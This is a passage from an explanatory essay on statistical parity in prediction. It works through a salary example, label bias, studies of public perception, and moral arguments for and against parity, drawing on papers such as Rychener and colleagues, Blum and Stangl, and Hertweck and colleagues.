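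Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, propose requiring parity only for predictions above a threshold. They have in mind cases where the highest predictions matter most, such as a hospital that gives intensive monitoring to patients with a high predicted risk, or an authority that offers subsidised housing to the applicants at the top of a list. They credit He and colleagues (2025) with a related proposal to require parity over chosen ranges of percentiles.

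Their definition requires that the same share of each group, q, have predictions at or below the threshold, and that the two CDFs be identical from the threshold upwards. Under the most accurate rule that meets both conditions, people ranked above q within their group get the average of the groups' predictions at their percentile, as under full parity, but never less than the threshold. Everyone else keeps their unconstrained prediction, reduced to the threshold if it is higher.

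In the salary example, take a threshold of 0.6 and let q be 70%, so that 30% of each group earn more than 0.6, as under full parity:

- Juniors with grades up to 0.6 keep their old pay.
- Juniors with grades between 0.6 and 0.7 earn 0.6.
- Juniors with higher grades earn between 0.6 and 0.75.
- Of the seniors, 70% keep their 0.5 and 30% earn between 0.6 and 0.75.

This adds 0.0099 in error, a little under half of what full parity adds. It also avoids the objection that parity exposes seniors to low pay, because no senior loses anything. Juniors' average pay falls to 0.44 while seniors' rises to 0.55, so the two groups no longer have the equal averages they had under the unconstrained predictor.

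The employer still can't tell which 30% of seniors deserve the higher salaries, so a lottery still decides who gets them. Le Nhat and colleagues also break ties with a little random noise, which would again decide which seniors are well paid.

### What the public calls discriminatory

Statistical parity would be hard to call unreasonable if ordinary people judged fairness by it. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which group criterion best matched people's judgements. They recruited 100 online participants for each of two scenarios, one about predicting whether defendants would commit another crime and one about predicting patients' risk of skin cancer.

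In each question, participants saw ten imaginary people of different races and sexes, their true outcomes, and the predictions of two algorithms. They chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why. A program picked each new question based on earlier answers, so at most 20 questions were enough to identify which of four criteria best fitted a participant's choices. The criteria were statistical parity and equality of three kinds of error rate.

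| Best match | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

(The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the algorithm misses.)

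The result surprised Srivastava and colleagues, who had predicted in their preregistration that most people would care about false positives and false negatives in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the medical one. The preference for parity varied little with participants' sex, race, education or politics.

The preference for parity may partly reflect how easy parity is to see. One participant whose answers matched it explained a choice by saying that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", without mentioning who had actually reoffended. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a version of the experiment that displayed all four measures. With 20 participants in each scenario, the answers of 17 matched parity for crime, but only 9 did for skin cancer. They describe this as a majority in both cases, although 9 out of 20 is less than half.

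The experiment also provides little evidence about the salary example. The two algorithms in each question were equally accurate, whereas parity raises the error in the salary example by half. Participants judged yes/no predictions, not salaries, and had nothing at stake. They were also younger and more liberal than the US population. The experiment did not test calibration or individual fairness, two of the main standards that favour the unconstrained predictor.

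In a separate survey, the same researchers asked people to choose between three algorithms:

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 86% | 86% | 86% |

Survey participants gave more weight to accuracy, and less to equality between the sexes, when the predictions concerned skin cancer than when they concerned flu symptoms. The same happened when the predictions affected jail time rather than bail. This suggests that support for equality weakens as mistakes become more serious, although the survey measured support for equal accuracy, not statistical parity.

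Other research partly supports the unconstrained predictor. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Saxena and colleagues asked people about three versions of individual fairness in loan decisions. People preferred to make each applicant's chance of approval proportional to their chance of being the best choice, which Srivastava and colleagues compare to calibration.

Later work has moved away from seeking one criterion for every case. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) uses people's answers to pairwise questions to build a measure of fairness for a given context. It also cites research on how well non-experts understand statistical parity and whether their understanding depends on the scenario.

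## When the recorded skill is itself biased

The salary example assumes that the employer knows exactly how skill depends on a candidate's grade and age. A real employer would have to learn this from records of past employees, such as managers' ratings. If managers underrated older staff, a predictor that fitted the ratings well would underestimate older employees' true skill. A constraint that made it less accurate on the ratings might then make it more accurate on true skill. Computer scientists call this kind of error in recorded outcomes label bias.

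Makhlouf and colleagues describe two cases of misleading records. One program predicted patients' future health spending from their past costs, and was biased against African Americans, who had spent less on health services than white patients. A child welfare tool in Allegheny County in the US depends partly on calls to a hotline, and callers report non-white families at a much higher rate than white ones. Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that accuracy is always relative to an imperfect outcome that someone chose to predict, so adjusting for fairness can improve accuracy in the sense that matters.

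### A constraint that improves accuracy

Rychener and colleagues give an example of this (Example 2.3), with a yes/no outcome and two unnamed groups. Suppose 400 people apply for jobs, 200 from each group, and half of each group has a high test score. The records are right about group 1 and wrong about group 0:

| 100 applicants each | True successes | Recorded successes |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, high score | 70 | 70 |
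| Group 1, low score | 30 | 30 |
| Group 0, high score | 70 | 40 |
| Group 0, low score | 30 | 40 |

The employer sees only the recorded successes. The rule that predicts them most accurately selects the high scorers in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which violates parity. The preprint's parity rule selects the high scorers in both groups.

| Rule | Wrong decisions, by the record | Wrong decisions, in truth |
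|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 35% | 40% |
| Parity, high scorers in both groups | 40% | 30% |

The two rules differ only in whether they select the 100 high scorers in group 0. According to the record, 40 of them would succeed, so rejecting them all makes 40 mistakes and selecting them all makes 60. In truth 70 would succeed, so rejecting them all makes 70 mistakes and selecting them all makes 30.

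Rychener and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the best predictor of the true outcome satisfies parity, so the constraint adds information missing from the record. They say such constraints do not always help, but cite experiments in which the constraints often did.

### The other half of group 0

The preprint calls this the optimal rule under parity, but other rules do equally well, as was also true of the published rule in the salary example. The recorded success rate in group 0 is 40% for both high and low scorers, so judged by the recorded data, it makes no difference which 100 of the 200 the employer selects.

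| Selected from group 0 | Wrong decisions, by the record | Wrong decisions, in truth |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 40% | 30% |
| A random half | 40% | 40% |
| Low scorers | 40% | 50% |

All three rules satisfy parity. Measured against the truth, choosing a random half does no better than the unconstrained rule, and choosing the low scorers does worse, so the gain doesn't come from parity alone.

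If the employer ignored group membership, it would find a recorded success rate of 55% among all high scorers and 35% among all low scorers. It would then select every high scorer even without a parity constraint, because it would be using group 1's accurate records to judge group 0. The result satisfies parity only because high scores are equally common in both groups.

Ignoring the group needs its own justification, whether the groups differ by age, race or sex. Rychener and colleagues describe their assumption as the protected attribute carrying no information about the true outcome once the other features are known. If so, a high score means the same thing in both groups, and the employer should ignore the group. But their formal condition is weaker, requiring only that people's true chances of success have the same distribution in both groups. That would also hold if group 0's low scorers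 had a 70% chance of success and its high scorers 30%. An employer who selected group 0's low scorers would then make 30% wrong decisions, and one who ignored the group would make 50%. An employer therefore has to know that the test works the same way in both groups, not only that the ideal rule would satisfy parity.

### What seniors' grades would have to show

The same reasoning gives an exact condition for the salary example. Suppose managers' ratings of seniors are still unrelated to grades, but seniors' true skill does depend on grades. Let c be the average increase in a senior's true skill for each extra point of grade. For juniors this increase is 1, and in the original example c is 0.

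Compared with the unconstrained predictor, the published parity rule adds (1 − p)²/12 to juniors' error, as before. For seniors, spreading out their pay adds p²/12, but the link between grade and skill takes away 2pc/12. Weighting the two groups by size gives:

change in true error = p(1 − p)(1 − 2c)/12

If c is 0, this change is the error that parity adds. If c is above 1/2, the change is negative and parity makes pay more accurate, whatever the share of juniors. So the published rule improves accuracy if an extra point of grade is worth more than half a point of a senior's true skill.

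The extreme case is c = 1, where seniors' true skill equals their grade and the ratings have missed this entirely. With equal numbers of juniors and seniors:

| Rule | Error against ratings | Error against true skill |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained predictor | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Parity by grade | 0.0625 | 0.021 |
| Parity by draw | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Parity by reversed grade | 0.0625 | 0.104 |
| Everyone's pay equals their grade | 0.083 | 0 |

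Parity by grade halves the true error, while the other two parity rules increase it. The last rule also satisfies parity and has no true error, but it looks worst when judged by the ratings. An employer that trusted old grades this much should pay people by them, and it would need a good reason to believe that a grade from 30 years ago still predicts skill so well.

### Records that are wrong but keep the order

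Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when a fairness constraint leads an employer with biased data to the rule that is truly best. They assume that good candidates make up the same share of each group and that the best rule is equally accurate for both. In the biased data, the disadvantaged group's successes may be missing or recorded as failures.

Take mislabelling first. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group, 50 with strong files and 50 with weak ones. Of those with strong files, 80% would succeed, and of those with weak files, 20%. The records turn half of the disadvantaged group's successes into failures:

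| Disadvantaged group | True successes | Recorded successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with strong files | 40 | 20 |
| 50 with weak files | 10 | 5 |

The unconstrained rule rejects this whole group, because even its strong applicants have a recorded success rate below 50%. Under parity, rejecting them all would mean also rejecting the other group's strong applicants. The employer does better to select the strong applicants in both groups. Measured against the record, wrong decisions rise from 45 to 55 out of 200, but the true number falls from 70 to 40, the lowest possible.

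This works because the biased records still rank strong applicants above weak ones, 20 successes to 5. The employer uses parity to set how many people to select and the records to choose them. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that three common models of data bias all preserve the order within a group. The bias in Rychener and colleagues' example destroys that order, and the seniors' files in the salary example never contained one.

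Sharma and Deshpande also derive exact conditions for recovery under parity. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, ν the share of its successes that the records list as failures, and δ the error rate of the best rule. If mislabelling is the only bias, their conditions reduce to:

1 − 2δ > 2rν(1 − δ)

In the example, the condition holds because 0.6 > 0.4. If the records mislabelled more than three quarters of the successes, it would fail, and the most accurate rule under parity would reject everyone.

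Equal opportunity here requires selecting the same share of each group's recorded successes, and Blum and Stangl's condition for it reduces to the same inequality. They are mistaken, though, to call parity inadequate against mislabelling. In their own model, changing people's labels does not change who is in the data, and the best rule still selects the same share of each group.

They are right about missing records. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group would succeed and the files identify them perfectly, but half of the disadvantaged group's successes never enter the data. That leaves 25 successes and 50 failures. The best rule selects 25 of these 75 people, or 33%, and 50% of the other group, so parity rules it out. Equal opportunity allows it, because it selects every recorded success in both groups. (Sharma and Deshpande's theorem promises recovery under parity here too, but this part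 appears to be wrong, because Blum and Stangl's example meets its conditions.)

Records often go missing in this way. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Bargh and colleagues call such cases selective labelling. They prove that a measure of population representativity, which an earlier report had applied to one such case, is equivalent to statistical parity. Using such a measure because successes are missing from the records can lead the employer to choose the wrong rule.

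An employer that knows how its records are biased can also correct them directly. In the last example, it could count each of the 25 remaining successes twice. Blum and Stangl show that simple reweighting can fail when some records are missing and others are mislabelled, but requiring equal opportunity can still recover the best rule. If several people have rated each case, the employer can combine their ratings. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) derives the combination with the fewest errors for any permitted gap between the groups' selection rates.

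Sharma and Deshpande extend their results on equal opportunity to more general data by letting the rule abstain when a person's chance of success is close to 50%. The employer could then ask a human to decide. If the rule in the salary example had to predict whether a candidate's skill is above 0.5, it would abstain on every senior.

### Ratings that are too low for every senior

Managers might instead underrate all seniors by the same amount. Suppose seniors' true skill is still uniform between 0 and 1, but their ratings are 0.2 lower, so that some fall below zero. The average rating is 0.3, and the unconstrained predictor pays every senior that amount. With equal numbers of juniors and seniors, the employer has these options:

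| Rule | Juniors' average pay | Seniors' pay | Error against true skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained predictor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.062 |
| Equal average pay | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.052 |
| Parity | 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.0725 |
| Unconstrained, with 0.2 added to seniors' ratings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

Requiring equal average pay helps because it raises every senior's pay by 0.1, though it also lowers every junior's by the same amount. Full parity also closes the gap in averages, but it spreads out seniors' pay at random and is less accurate than the unconstrained predictor. Parity would be more accurate than the unconstrained predictor only if managers underrated seniors by more than 0.289, the standard deviation of skill. Even then, equal average pay would be more accurate than parity by 0.021.

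So biased ratings can justify constraining the predictor without justifying statistical parity as the constraint. The best remedy is to correct the ratings, but to do that the employer would need to know how large the bias is.

### Are the groups really equal?

All these corrections rely on a belief about the groups that the biased records cannot confirm. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss a well-known account of such beliefs that Sorelle Friedler and colleagues published in 2016. It separates the qualities on which a decision should depend, such as skill, from the evidence about them, such as test scores, and contrasts two views of how these are related:

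- "What you see is what you get": the evidence is a good guide, so a difference between groups in the evidence reflects a real difference.
- "We're all equal": the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, so any difference in the evidence comes from faulty measurement.

Hertweck and colleagues conclude from this account that parity should be used if and only if the groups are equally able and measurement makes them look unequal. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) warns that parity can make a model useless when groups do differ, and gives the example of predicting physical strength while requiring parity between men and women.

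Neither view fits the salary example. The employer can't judge seniors' skill from their grades, because the two are unrelated. Juniors and seniors are equally skilled and their grades have the same distribution, so the measurement doesn't make seniors look worse. The rule therefore gives no reason for parity in the original example. It does recommend parity if managers' ratings are 0.2 too low, but equal average pay is then more accurate.

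The ratings alone cannot show which view is right. An average rating of 0.3 could mean that managers underrate seniors by 0.2, or that seniors are less skilled by that amount. The employer would need other evidence, such as an objective measure of the work a sample of seniors produces.

### Skill that injustice has held back

Even if seniors really were less skilled, there might be a moral case for parity. Hertweck and colleagues distinguish measurement bias from what they call life's bias, which affects how far people develop the potential they were born with. They take an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women have repaid loans less reliably than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, which would be measurement bias. Or women may be more likely to be single parents, which makes repayment harder. That would be life's bias.

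Individual women are not responsible for measurement bias or life's bias. If that is why measurement bias makes a decision unfair, life's bias should make it unfair too. Hertweck and colleagues add that only unjust forms of life's bias need correcting. Some philosophers think, for instance, that it is not unjust for children to benefit from bedtime stories, even if parents in some cultures read to their children more often. On this view, parity is appropriate if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias makes them look unequal or an unjust form of life's bias makes them become unequal.

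They develop this principle and then reject it with two counterexamples. In the first, discrimination has forced a poorer group to live near chemical factories, where pollution makes a severe congenital disorder more common. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies which pregnancies need it. Because of this injustice, members of the poorer group get the treatment more often, which violates parity. Yet nobody has a reason to want a different decision, because everyone who needs the treatment gets it and nobody else does. Enforcing parity would harm at least one person without helping anyone.

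In the second counterexample, rescue drones search for people after a flood. Sending them to the crowded city saves the most lives, but it leaves members of one group, who live mainly in the suburbs, ten times less likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think parity is fairer here even if no injustice led the groups to live apart, because everyone has an equal need to be saved. They admit that this case is weaker than the first, and would accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

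Suppose that discrimination early in their careers kept seniors out of jobs where they could have gained experience, and that this lowered their skill by 0.2. The ratings are now accurate, but the salaries are the same as in the last table. The principle recommends parity, because seniors had the same potential and lost skill through injustice. But seniors' pay under parity ranges from 0.15 to 0.65, so a policy meant to compensate them would leave 30% of them, selected by their grades, with less than the 0.3 they earn without it. Equal average pay would give every senior 0.1 more.

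The counterexamples also help show what is unusual about the salary example. The argument about the treatment does not apply to it, because a senior with little skill has good reason to want an inaccurate salary. The argument about the drones does not support parity there either. Equal chances of rescue would shift help towards people who get very little of it, whereas seniors in the original example already earn as much as juniors on average.

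Injustice in seniors' careers might also affect which reasons an employer may use to justify unequal pay. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, argue that statistical parity and predictive parity, a relative of calibration, lie on one spectrum. The right point on it for a given decision depends on which causes of a difference count as a business necessity. An employer could pay seniors less for having less experience if experience counts. The case for statistical parity is stronger if experience does not count because past discrimination distorted it.

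### How strong is the case against parity?

Critics of parity have relied heavily on two papers, Dwork et al. (2012) and Hardt et al. (2016). In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examines their arguments, finds the case against parity "rather weak", and argues that parity plays a distinctive role in fairness.

A common objection to parity is that it forbids even a perfect predictor when the groups have different outcomes. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) limits this objection to cases where the difference in outcomes is unobjectionable. If the records are biased, a predictor's perfect match with them is not in itself a reason to use it. The objection also does not apply to the salary example, where a perfect predictor would satisfy parity.

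Another objection is that parity permits careless or malicious choices within a group, as in Dwork and colleagues' examples. Zhu and Ryzhov (2022), in *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups*, answer this much as Xu and Strohmer do, by choosing the policy that is best for the employer among those that satisfy parity. They adopt parity partly because bias in education and test design can affect applicants' scores. They tested their method on simulated data and on records of more than 20,000 law students, and report that it achieves fairness with a negligible loss of performance in many practical situations.

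The law students' records helped rank candidates within both groups, which the seniors' files cannot do. So Räz may be right that the standard arguments against parity are weak, and Rychener and colleagues may still have found a case where parity works badly.
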